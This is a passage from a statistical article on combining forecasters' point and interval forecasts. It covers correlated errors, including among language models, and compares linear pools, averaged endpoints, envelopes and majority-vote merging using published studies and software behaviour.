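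However, imposing a correlation is a crude remedy. Raising the assumed correlation from 0.9 to 0.95 makes the interval in the table 44% wider, and few panels have enough data to distinguish between those two values. The interval would have included 3.0% only if the assumed correlation had been at least 0.94. That doesn't make 0.94 the right value, since even a calibrated 95% interval misses one outcome in twenty.

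The method also assumes that disagreement reflects the forecasters' full individual errors. After the imitation described above, $d^2$ falls from 0.3 to 0.075. Someone who still assumed a correlation of 0.7 would issue an interval of ±0.85, which is half the correct width and would cover 67% of outcomes. A panel with a record of past errors can avoid this by estimating $\sigma$ directly from those errors.

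### Should the interval describe a typical forecaster?

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker who consults several experts should assign the combined forecast the same uncertainty as a forecast drawn at random from the panel. By the identity above, this means adding disagreement to the squared error of the average.

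They compare three measures of uncertainty, each calculated from past errors:

- The conventional measure is the root mean squared error of the average forecast.
- Their own measure averages the squared errors of all forecasters in all periods, and then takes the square root.
- A measure that David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip proposed as a benchmark for Federal Reserve policymakers takes each forecaster's root mean squared error and averages these over the panel.

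In our example the conventional measure is 0.872, while the Federal Reserve benchmark and Lahiri and colleagues' measure are both 1. These last two differ only if some forecasters are more accurate than others. With standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.5, as in the previous section, the Federal Reserve benchmark is still 1 but Lahiri and colleagues' measure is 1.06, because squaring gives more weight to the least accurate forecasters.

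Lahiri and colleagues applied the measures to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1991 to 2017, covering 90 to 100 forecasters over 108 quarters. Nearly 70% of the possible forecasts were missing, so they filled the gaps by simulation. For inflation one quarter ahead, the conventional measure was 0.830 percentage points, the Federal Reserve benchmark 1.158 and their own measure 1.167. The last two were close at every horizon for both growth and inflation, so the important choice is whether to describe the average forecast or a typical forecaster.

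The next table compares those two measures. If we ignore bias, the ratio of their squares is a rough estimate of the error correlation. The last column shows the actual coverage of a typical forecaster's 95% interval when it is centered on the average forecast, assuming the average's errors are normal.

| Forecast | Error of the average forecast | Error of a typical forecaster | Implied error correlation | Actual coverage |
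|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.830 | 1.167 | 0.51 | 99.4% |
| Inflation, five quarters ahead | 1.064 | 1.305 | 0.66 | 98.4% |
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 1.402 | 1.642 | 0.73 | 97.8% |
| Output growth, five quarters ahead | 2.104 | 2.272 | 0.86 | 96.6% |

The correlation is higher at the longer horizon for both variables, as we would expect if unforeseeable events have more time to happen. The correlation of 0.7 in our example is within the range.

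Lahiri and colleagues give three reasons for their view. First, a policymaker who hears experts disagree has grounds to be less sure of their average. Second, in Bayesian model averaging, the variance of a prediction includes the spread between the models' predictions as well as the uncertainty within each model. Third, central banks' fan charts, which show bands of uncertainty around a forecast, will lose credibility if outcomes fall outside the bands too often. Lahiri and colleagues answer the complaint that their own bands are wide by quoting the statistician David Draper: "which is worse - widening the bands now or missing the truth later?"

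The objection to this band around the average forecast is that it should contain the outcome 95% of the time but contains it more often. In our example, a typical forecaster's error variance of 1 is the sum of 0.76 for the average's error and 0.24 for disagreement among forecasters. Putting the typical forecaster's interval around the average treats the forecasters' errors as perfectly correlated, which gives 97.5% coverage, as in the previous section.

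The extra width matters little in this example but more when the forecasters' errors are less correlated. For inflation one quarter ahead, the interval would be 41% wider than necessary and the average interval score would worsen from 3.88 to 4.63.

I don't think the analogy with model averaging justifies the proposal. In model averaging, the weights are the probabilities that each model is the right one, and the spread between models reflects doubt about which one is right. A linear pool of the forecasters' distributions includes disagreement for the same reason. In the factor model, no forecaster is the right one. The forecasters differ because of their individual errors, and averaging removes most of those errors.

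Draper's question is more serious, because past errors can understate future ones. The years from 1991 to 2017 include neither the pandemic nor the energy shock of 2026, so adding a margin for such events would be reasonable. But disagreement among forecasters is a poor guide to the size of that margin, since it would add nothing if they all agreed. It widens the interval by 41% for inflation one quarter ahead but by only 8% for growth five quarters ahead, where forecasters share most of their errors and a surprise has the most time to occur.

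Lahiri and colleagues' measure is right for someone who will rely on a single forecaster without knowing which is best. The distinction matters a great deal in household surveys. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey from 1979 to 2017, the average of the inflation forecasts had an error of 1.79 points, while the typical forecast had an error of 2.96. Each "forecaster" was itself an average of about 13 people of similar age, sex and income, so individual households must have done worse.

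### Shared errors among language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now produce a panel of forecasts within minutes. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and researchers have begun to measure how much their errors coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The rate was 60% among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random, and 42% among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

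These agreement rates can't go into the variance formula because they are not error correlations. Kim and colleagues' third test comes closer to measuring error correlation. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. Their regression implies an error correlation of about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which would appear in every model's error.

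Such errors make majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the relationship between sentences. By the headcount formula in the previous section, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6.

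The most direct measurement for forecasting comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. Because the models might have seen some of the answers in training, Spiro also calculated the correlations without 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with great confidence, and the average was 0.78. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared bias is in addition to the correlation.

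With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones by the headcount formula, slightly fewer than Spiro's figure of about 1.3. If their errors on numerical forecasts also had a correlation of 0.77, 95% intervals from the independence formula would cover 78% of outcomes.

Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise, which is a stronger claim than the correlation supports. He defines an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so his errors include the unpredictable part of each outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no training data in common. Including the unpredictable part suits our purpose, because a prediction interval has to allow for it too. But it makes 0.77 a poor measure of how similar the models are. It also complicates Spiro's comparison with human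 forecasters, whose correlations he puts at 0.1 to 0.3 from an older study with different questions.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measured the distance between AI models' forecasts. The difference between two forecasts on the same question equals the difference between their errors, because the outcome cancels. Any error the models share also cancels, so the distance reflects only their individual errors. The researchers gave five models the results of searches on 113 Metaculus questions and looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among them. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while those of Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more.

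The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, without calculating confidence intervals. They consider the ranking more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

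Douven (2026) found a similar pattern in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. He trained a regression to combine probabilities from 15 models and tested it on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training ended. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and almost none with its accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Nine of the weights were negative, as was the less accurate forecaster's weight in the previous section.

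The regression reduced the average squared error from 0.313 for the plain average to 0.241, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. Douven's models had no access to the internet, so their forecasts were unusually weak.

Large panels of models don't reliably do better than small ones. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, grouped 70 model forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the 16, a suitably weighted pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest single model. Adding more models didn't consistently improve the forecasts, as we would expect if the first two had already cancelled most of the error that could cancel.

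All these forecasts are probabilities of yes/no events, which don't need prediction intervals. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search give numerical estimates of 16 American economic indicators, including inflation, every hour until the official release. Over six months the best model, GPT-5, matched the consensus of professional economists on a score that weights each indicator by its effect on share prices. Zhao and colleagues found no evidence that the models copied that consensus. Because the scores rate each model separately, they don't measure the correlation between the models' errors, and we can't use them to work out how wide an interval around several models' average should be. Given the shared errors in the other studies, it would be hard to justify assuming that these errors are independent.

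Language models could also make human forecasters' errors more alike, if many people consult the same few systems. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, he estimated that the models had moved the human forecasts 2% of the way towards their own, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%. Metaculus forecasters are far more accurate than the models he tested, so they had less reason than most people to follow the models.

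## Averaging distributions, averaging endpoints and voting on intervals

Several methods build a combined interval from the distributions or intervals that the forecasters supply, without estimating error correlations. Each method still implies something about how the errors depend on one another. In the example of five forecasters with an error correlation of 0.7, all the methods in this section give wider intervals than necessary, some slightly and others by half.

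### The variance of a linear pool

Drawing a number from a linear pool, the weighted average of the forecasters' distributions, amounts to picking forecaster $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then drawing from her distribution, which has mean $f_i$ and variance $v_i$. Her draws have an average squared distance of $v_i + (f_i - f_c)^2$ from the pool's mean $f_c$. Averaging over the forecasters gives

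$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_i w_i (f_i - f_c)^2 .$$

The first sum is the average of the forecasters' variances and the second is their disagreement.

In our example, every variance is 1 and disagreement is 0.24 on average. Averaging the forecasts subtracts the disagreement from the forecasters' error variance, so the average forecast has an error variance of 0.76. The pool instead adds the disagreement, so its average variance is 1.24. This is too large by 0.48, or twice the disagreement.

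No correlation could justify the pool's variance of 1.24, since the average forecast's error variance is only 1 even when the errors are perfectly correlated. The pool's variance also falls as the correlation rises, when it should increase. If the five errors were independent, the average forecast's error variance would fall to 0.2, but the pool's variance would rise to 1.8 because the forecasts would lie further apart. The two variances are equal only if the errors are identical.

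At a correlation of 0.7, the pool's 95% interval is modestly too wide. It is about ±2.2 and covers 98.6% of outcomes. Its average interval score is about 4.5, compared with 4.08 for the correct interval and 4.68 for a single forecaster's.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

The excess width also occurs with distributions other than the normal. Stephen Hora showed in 2004 that a linear pool of two distinct calibrated densities can't be calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended this to any number of calibrated forecasts and any kind of distribution, and proved that the pool is always too spread out if the forecasts differ and all have positive weights.

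Their proof uses the PIT, the probability that a forecast distribution gave to values at or below the outcome. The pool's distribution is an average of the forecasters' distributions, so its PIT is the same average of their PITs:

$$Z_{\text{pool}} = \sum_i w_i Z_i .$$

A calibrated forecaster's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The pool's PIT is the average of the forecasters' PITs, so its variance is at most 1/12, and it reaches 1/12 only if the forecasters' PITs are perfectly correlated. Evenly spread PITs that are perfectly correlated must be identical, which would make the forecasts identical too. When the forecasts differ, the pool's PITs therefore bunch towards the middle, as they do for any forecast that is too wide.

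The theorem concerns the variance of the PITs, so it does not imply that every interval from the pool will cover too much. For example, two calibrated forecasters could have PITs that add up to 0.0499 whenever either is below 0.0499, follow the mirror image of this pattern near 1, and are equal in between. The pool's PIT would then be just under 0.025 on nearly 5% of occasions and just over 0.975 on nearly another 5%. Its 95% interval would cover just over 90% of outcomes, although the variance of its PITs would be below 1/12.

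That is as bad as it can get for calibrated forecasters. For any small $\varepsilon$, let $g(z)=\max(0,\,2-z/\varepsilon)$. This function is at least 1 when $z\le\varepsilon$, and its average over an evenly spread PIT is $2\varepsilon$. It is also convex, so its value at an average of several PITs is no more than the average of its values at each of them. Therefore

$$P(Z_{\text{pool}}\le\varepsilon)\;\le\; E\,g(Z_{\text{pool}})\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,E\,g(Z_i)=2\varepsilon .$$

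With $\varepsilon=0.025$ at each end, the pool's 95% interval misses at most 10% of outcomes, however the forecasters' errors depend on one another.

### Pooling overconfident forecasters

Linear pools often perform well in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest this is because the component distributions are frequently too narrow, and the extra spread from pooling partly makes up for it.

The two errors can cancel in the example of the five forecasters. Suppose their real errors still have a standard deviation of 1, but each forecaster believes it is 0.72. Their 95% intervals, at ±1.41, then contain only 84% of outcomes. This much overconfidence is realistic, since a study cited on freerangestats.info found that nominal 95% intervals from statistical methods contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes. The pool's average variance is now 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76, which is exactly right, and its 95%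 interval covers about 94% of outcomes.

This repair depends on luck, because how much forecasters disagree is not connected to how much they understate their errors. The five economists who forecast inflation of 1.6% to 2.0% had a disagreement of 0.02. If each had reported a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, their pool would have given a 95% interval from 0.78% to 2.82%, compared with 0.82% to 2.78% without the disagreement. Inflation of 3.0% is outside both intervals. Pooling helps least when overconfident forecasters agree, and forecasters who share most of their errors tend to agree.

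### Removing disagreement from the pool

Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, argue that disagreement should not affect the width. Their remedy is the centred linear pool, which moves every forecaster's distribution to the combined forecast before averaging them. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' variances, with no added term for disagreement. In our example that is 1 instead of 1.24. This is still above 0.76 because the centred pool does not account for the errors that averaging cancels, but the excess is half as large.

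Their first argument is about bias. If each forecaster's stated variance is right on average, both pools are too wide, and the ordinary pool is worse by the average disagreement. The second is about timing. A useful measure of uncertainty should be high when large errors are likely. Knüppel and Krüger show that disagreement adds no information about the size of the combined error, once the average variance is known, if four conditions hold:

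- The forecasters all have the same bias.
- The weights minimize the squared error of the combined forecast.
- The forecasts and errors are jointly normal.
- The forecasters' stated variances change over time only through a factor that scales everyone's uncertainty together.

They also find that when the forecasters are equally accurate, the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate also give the ordinary pool the most excess variance. This follows from the same identity as before, because if the forecasters' average squared error is fixed, a smaller error in the combined forecast means more disagreement. Choosing weights by how well the whole distribution scores therefore tends to shift weight towards one forecaster, which keeps the pool from becoming too wide. In one of Knüppel and Krüger's simulations with two forecasters, the best point forecast gave the first a weight of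 0.40, but the ordinary pool scored best with a weight of 0.24 and the centred pool with 0.37.

Their main empirical test combined two models of American inflation, with equal weights, for the quarters from the end of 1964 to mid-2018.

| Horizon | Average variance of the two models | Disagreement | Variance of the linear pool | Average squared error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
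| One quarter | 1.494 | 0.124 | 1.618 | 1.031 |
| Two quarters | 2.210 | 0.275 | 2.485 | 1.502 |

The centred pool scored better at both horizons, on a measure that rewards getting the mean and variance right. The differences were small, 1.327 against 1.334 and 1.510 against 1.523, and only the second was statistically significant. Disagreement had a correlation of about 0.1 with the squared error, compared with nearly 0.4 for the models' average variance. When Knüppel and Krüger used both to predict the squared error, the coefficient on disagreement, which a linear pool implicitly sets to 1, was slightly negative and not significantly different from zero.

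The table also shows that the main problem was the width of the models' own distributions rather than their disagreement. At one quarter, disagreement plus the combined forecast's squared error equals the models' own average squared error, 1.155. The models' average variance was 1.494, which is 29% higher, so both pools started with components that were too wide. Removing disagreement was therefore bound to help. It would have hurt with the overconfident forecasters described above, because the centred pool's 95% interval would be ±1.41, the same as each forecaster's, and would cover 89% of outcomes instead of the ordinary pool's 94%.

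In a second test, on 15 models of monthly American share returns from 1990 to 2015, the two pools had the same score to three decimal places. The models' average variance was 23.2 and their disagreement was 0.06.

Knüppel and Krüger make the stronger case about what should set the width. Overconfidence is a fault in the individual distributions, and they recommend correcting it there before pooling. An ordinary pool may still be safer for a new panel whose members are likely to be overconfident, because there are no past outcomes on which to base a correction. Knüppel and Krüger also accept that disagreement can be a reasonable second-best measure of uncertainty when a large panel supplies only point forecasts.

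### Averaging the endpoints

For normal 95% intervals, averaging the lower endpoints and the upper endpoints separately gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,(f_i \pm 1.96\,\sigma_i) = f_c \pm 1.96\sum_i w_i\sigma_i ,$$

which is the interval for a combined error with standard deviation $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i$. That is the true standard deviation only if every pair of errors has a correlation of 1. Anyone who averages endpoints therefore treats the errors as perfectly correlated, whether or not they mean to.

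With positive weights, this can't understate the true standard deviation. No correlation is higher than 1, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_c)=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j \;\le\; \sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\sigma_i\sigma_j = \Bigl(\sum_i w_i\sigma_i\Bigr)^2 .$$

In our example, the result is a ±1.96 interval around the average, which covers 97.5% of outcomes and scores better than the linear pool's. The centred pool gives the same interval when forecasters are equally confident, as they are here.

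Averaging endpoints is simple, and this result makes it a reasonable default for forecasters whose own intervals are about right. Peter Ellis asked whether averaging would help if the original intervals were too narrow. It helps only by making the centre more accurate, since the width stays at the average of the component widths.

The inequality holds for standard deviations whatever the shape of the distributions, but the endpoints of prediction intervals are quantiles. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) points out that averaging endpoints means averaging quantiles, and that a quantile of an average error can be larger than the average of the quantiles.

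Suppose each of five forecasters usually has an error of at most 0.1 but misses by 10 on 4% of occasions, as often too high as too low. An interval of ±0.1 covers 96% of outcomes, so it is a valid 95% interval for any of them. If their errors are identical, the averaged interval of ±0.1 also covers 96%. If their errors are independent, a single large miss moves the average by 2, and the chance that at least one of the five has a large miss is 18%. The averaged interval then covers only about 82% of outcomes, even though averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.9. Independence therefore makes the averaged interval too narrow in this example, although it makes averaged intervals wider than necessary when errors are normal.

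Averaging the endpoints of five 95% intervals can produce an interval that misses the outcome up to 25% of the time. This can happen when no two of the five miss on the same occasion and each miss is large enough to make the averaged interval miss too. The rate can't exceed 25%, because the averaged interval contains the outcome whenever all five intervals do.

### The envelope

The most cautious way to combine intervals is the envelope, which runs from the lowest lower endpoint to the highest upper endpoint. It contains every forecaster's interval, so it covers at least as many outcomes as any one forecaster's intervals do. If one forecaster's 95% intervals cover at least 95% of outcomes, so does the envelope, regardless of the dependence between the forecasters' errors or the shape of the distributions.

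The guarantee makes the envelope too wide. In our example the average distance between the highest and lowest of the five forecasts is 1.27, and the envelope adds all of this to the width of a single forecaster's interval. It is therefore 5.19 wide on average, 52% wider than necessary, and covers 99.6% of outcomes. Its average score of about 5.2 is worse than a single forecaster's. Adding forecasters can only widen the envelope. With fifty, its average width would be about 6.4, although the correct interval would be slightly narrower than with five.

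Keeping only the points that all the intervals contain, by contrast, gives an interval that is too narrow. This intersection misses the outcome whenever any one of the intervals does, so for five 95% intervals its guaranteed coverage is only 75%.

### Keeping what most intervals contain

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, study a rule between these extremes. The combined set consists of the points that more than half of the forecasters' intervals contain. If each interval has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, the combined set has coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ under any dependence between the intervals.

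The proof takes a few lines. Let $M$ be the share of the $n$ intervals that miss the outcome. Its expected value is the average of the forecasters' miss probabilities, which is at most $\alpha$. Dependence doesn't matter here, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The vote excludes the outcome only if $M$ is at least one half. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: if $M\ge\frac12$ on a fraction $p$ of occasions, those occasions alone contribute at least $p/2$ to its average. So

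$$P(\text{the vote misses}) = P\!\left(M\ge\tfrac12\right)\le 2\,E[M]\le 2\alpha .$$

With an odd number $n$ of forecasters, the vote misses only if at least $(n+1)/2$ of their intervals miss, which improves the bound to $2\alpha n/(n+1)$. For five 95% intervals, the vote misses at most 8.3% of the time.

Gasparin and Ramdas describe a worst case that attains this bound. On 8.3% of occasions, exactly three of the five forecasters miss, with every trio equally likely, and on the rest nobody does. Each forecaster is in three fifths of the trios, so each misses 5% of the time, as a 95% interval should. But every miss falls on an occasion when the majority is wrong.

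Real forecasters' misses are unlikely to follow this worst-case pattern. If all the intervals have the same width, the vote normally gives an interval of that width around the median forecast, which in our example is the median ±1.96. The median's error has a standard deviation of 0.887, slightly more than the average's 0.872, so the interval covers 97.3% of outcomes and its score is 4.26. Someone who needs a guarantee of 95% can ask the five forecasters for 97% intervals, because the vote then misses at most 2 × 3% × 5/6 = 5% of outcomes. In the example, it would cover 98.6%.

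The table compares the methods for the five forecasters. The last column gives each method's lowest possible coverage with five calibrated forecasters, whatever their distributions and however their errors depend on one another.

| Method | Average width | Actual coverage at ρ = 0.7 | Average interval score | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.3 | 98.6% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Averaged endpoints | 3.9 | 97.5% | 4.2 | 75% |
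| Majority vote | 3.9 | 97.3% | 4.3 | 91.7% |
| Envelope | 5.2 | 99.6% | 5.2 | 95% |

The vote gives up almost nothing compared with averaging endpoints and has a far better guarantee. But it suits two forecasters poorly, because "more than half" then means both, so the result is the intersection of their intervals. That intersection covers 91.7% of outcomes at a correlation of 0.7 and can never cover more than the individual intervals. Voting can also produce an empty set or several separate pieces, though Gasparin and Ramdas found in their simulations that it nearly always produced a single interval.

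Replacing the vote's fixed threshold of one half with a random number between 0 and 1 gives a stronger guarantee. If 80% of the intervals contain the outcome, the combined set has an 80% chance of containing it, so the coverage equals the forecasters' average coverage. Choosing one forecaster's interval at random gives the same coverage. With either method, a person who dislikes the result can draw again, and Gasparin and Ramdas recommend the fixed threshold when people are involved in the analysis.

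All of these guarantees assume that the component intervals achieve their nominal coverage. If five nominal 95% intervals really cover 84% of outcomes, the vote's guaranteed coverage falls from 91.7% to 73%, and undercoverage is a bigger problem than unknown dependence. In the earlier case of forecasters who believed their standard deviation to be 0.72, the vote would cover 89% of outcomes.

### Results for statistical forecasts

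Ellis tested the envelope on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a forecasting contest from 2000. He combined exponential smoothing with an ARIMA model and reported the share of outcomes inside each interval on freerangestats.info.

| Intervals | Nominal 80% | Nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 75% | 90% |
| ARIMA | 74% | 88% |
| Envelope of the two | 83% | 94% |

The envelope came closest to its nominal coverage at both levels because its excess width offset the overconfidence of the two models. The models also tended to miss the same outcomes. At the 95% level, they missed 10% and 12% of outcomes. If these misses had been independent, both models would have missed the same outcome about 1.2% of the time. The envelope misses only when both models do, and it missed 6% of outcomes.

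Ellis adopted the rule for the R package forecastHybrid, which uses the most extreme endpoints of all its component models (freerangestats.info, 2016). The rule caused trouble when the package combined more than two models. In *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, Ellis (2016) quotes a critic of the package: "you only need one bad model, and the prediction intervals are screwed." He agrees that the intervals in the critic's example, which combined five methods, were much too wide.

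He then tried the two-model envelope on a larger collection that added data from the earlier M1 competition and a set of tourism data. For monthly and quarterly series, the 95% intervals worked well and were better than those of the individual models. Their 80% intervals were too wide in the M3 and tourism data but not in M1. For yearly series, even the envelope was too narrow at both levels in all three collections. The envelope takes no account of how overconfident its component models are, so it is unlikely to suit all of these series.

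The 2018 M4 competition asked entrants for 95% intervals on 100,000 series. According to *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020), Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Richmond Jose later combined the intervals of statistical methods for all the series. The two best rules overall were interior trimming and taking the median of the lower and upper endpoints separately. Interior trimming discards some of the highest lower endpoints and lowest upper endpoints, then averages the rest. This gives wider intervals than plain averaging, so its success suggests that the component intervals were too narrow. The median is useful because it limits the harm that one very bad model can do.

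*A simple combination of univariate models* describes a contest entry that also used the median, taking it across four models' point forecasts and intervals. The entry came sixth for both.

The two most accurate methods did better. *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, from the organizers' university, the University of Nicosia, reports that both specified their 95% intervals correctly and were the first methods known to the organizers to do so. The second-place method was a combination by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, as *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) notes. This method put its intervals around the combined forecast and took their width from the intervals of three simple methods.

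This is weaker evidence for plain averaging than it appears, because the three weights may not have been equal. The 2019 paper describes them as equal, but *M4 methodology*, the entrants' own account, says their method finds a linear combination of the intervals. If the entrants fitted the weights to known outcomes, the fitting corrected the intervals' width, and the good coverage came from that correction.

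### Results for human judgments

People's intervals tend to be far more overconfident than those of statistical models. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed answers from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 finance students, who had given 90% intervals for 20 quantities such as the length of the Orinoco river. Individual intervals contained the true value 33% of the time on general knowledge questions and 22% on economics and finance questions.

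Park and Budescu formed random groups of up to 64 people and combined their intervals in several ways. Averaging the endpoints or taking their medians improved coverage only slowly, and coverage never came near 90%. Our formulas explain this if errors are normal and unbiased. A 90% interval that covers only 33% of outcomes then extends just 0.43 standard deviations of the person's error to each side of its center. Averaging endpoints keeps this width, so even with an unlimited number of people, coverage could reach 90% only if the correlation between their errors was below 0.07.

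The envelope's coverage was too high instead, reaching 100% in large groups. Park and Budescu proposed a compromise, Quartiles, which takes the lower quartile of the lower endpoints and the upper quartile of the upper ones. Its coverage came much closer to 90% with only about four people, and barely changed as more were added.

They also tried probability averaging, which turns each interval into a normal distribution and averages the distributions. This is normally a linear pool, but the formula they give leaves out the disagreement between forecasters, so their version resembles Knüppel and Krüger's centred pool. It worked well on one of the two sets of questions but gave intervals that were too wide on the other.

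In two further data sets, the best rule depended on who gave the intervals. In one, 25 students gave 80% intervals for quantities such as car prices. The average, the median and probability averaging never covered more than 65%, while Quartiles reached 81.5% with groups of eight. In the other, 63 business students forecast share prices, and their individual 90% intervals already covered 82%. Quartiles and probability averaging both exceeded 90% with groups of four or more, and the envelope of eight people covered 99.4%. The average and the median did best here, especially the median.

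Park and Budescu also scored the methods on two questions from the first study, using the interval score with its sign reversed and a different scale. Quartiles and the median scored best, followed by averaging and probability averaging, and the envelope got rapidly worse as the groups grew. Two questions are too few to rank the methods with confidence. Across all 20 questions, only averaging and Quartiles consistently scored better in larger groups. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show which of the two scored higher.

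Most of these quantities were facts that the participants could have looked up, and errors about facts may be less correlated than errors about the future. Anil Gaba, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler tested professionals on real forecasts. Park and Budescu report that 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% intervals for five quantities one, two and three months ahead. The pattern was similar, in that the envelope of 20 analysts' intervals covered nearly 100% of outcomes, while averages and medians remained overconfident. Probability averaging removed much of the overconfidence.

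In the 2017 published version of *Combining interval forecasts*, Gaba and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how dependent their forecasts are on one another. Neither can be determined from a single set of intervals. Five narrow intervals that nearly coincide could come from five excellent forecasters or from five overconfident ones who share a mistake, and every rule in this section would give the same result in both cases.

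## Estimating the correlations between forecasters' errors

A single set of forecasts can't reveal how closely the forecasters' errors are related, but a record of past errors can. If all $n$ forecasters predicted the same $T$ outcomes, the usual estimate of the covariance between forecasters $i$ and $j$ is

$$\hat\Sigma_{ij}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_{i,t}-\bar e_i)(e_{j,t}-\bar e_j),$$

where $e_{i,t}$ is forecaster $i$'s error about outcome $t$ and $\bar e_i$ is her average error. Putting these estimates into $w'\Sigma w$ gives the variance of the combined error, and the interval follows from it as before.

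### Correlations in forecasting software

SAS offers this calculation as an alternative to its old default of zero correlation. According to Blair and colleagues, the STDERR=ESTCORR setting takes each component's standard deviation from that component's own model and estimates only the correlations from past errors. Users can also specify a number of periods, TAU. The software then divides the history into segments of that length, working backwards from the latest observation, and uses the correlation in the latest segment for all future dates.

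Short segments adapt to change but estimate the correlation poorly. If 12 months of errors show a correlation of 0.7, a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from 0.21 to 0.91. When the weights are equal, this uncertainty affects the prediction interval less than the wide range suggests. For the average of two forecasts whose errors have standard deviations of 1, the two limits give 95% prediction intervals of ±1.52 and ±1.92. If the true correlation is anywhere in that range, even the narrower interval is closer to the correct width than the ±1.39 given by the independence formula.

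The R package fable makes a similar calculation by default. It estimates the correlations from the component models' residuals, which are the differences between the observed data and the models' fitted values. Hyndman (2021) argues for this in *Quantile forecasting with ensembles and combinations*. Amarjit, a user of the package, quotes the central point in a forum thread about the calculation, titled *fable*, which is that quantiles can't simply be averaged, so the forecaster has to account for the correlations between the components' errors. Hyndman also reports that allowing for the similarity of an exponential smoothing model and an ARIMA model worked better than mixing their simulated futures. Such a mixture is a linear pool, which is too wide when its components are calibrated.

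Amarjit tried to reproduce the standard deviations that the fable package gives for the average of two ARIMA models' forecasts of the Central African Republic's exports. The models were fitted to data up to 2012. Amarjit first used the correlation between their errors in the next five years and got standard deviations that rose from 2.66 to 4.40. The package's rose from 2.63 to 4.35, and Amarjit matched them exactly after switching to the correlation between the models' residuals. The two sets differ by only 1%, but five errors are far too few to show that residual correlations are generally good enough.

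The package also uses the same correlation at every horizon. In the American survey that Lahiri and colleagues studied, the implied correlation for inflation was 0.51 one quarter ahead and 0.66 five quarters ahead. Using 0.51 at both horizons would make the five-quarter interval for an average of five forecasters about 9% too narrow, even if every forecaster's standard deviation were right.

When the component distributions are not all normal, fable gives only a point forecast for the combination. In the forum thread *Prediction interval for a simple average forecast combination*, Hyndman suggests simulating future paths instead. He applied this to four models of Australian spending on eating out. Over two years, the 95% intervals for the average had an interval score of 408, which was worse than the scores of three of the four models. He later got much better results by dropping a neural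 network from the combination.

He considered the simulated intervals appropriate, but they may not be, because the package's code, at least in its October 2023 version, simulates each model separately and then averages the paths. Separate random draws are independent, so this appears to bring back the independence formula.

### Residuals and real forecast errors

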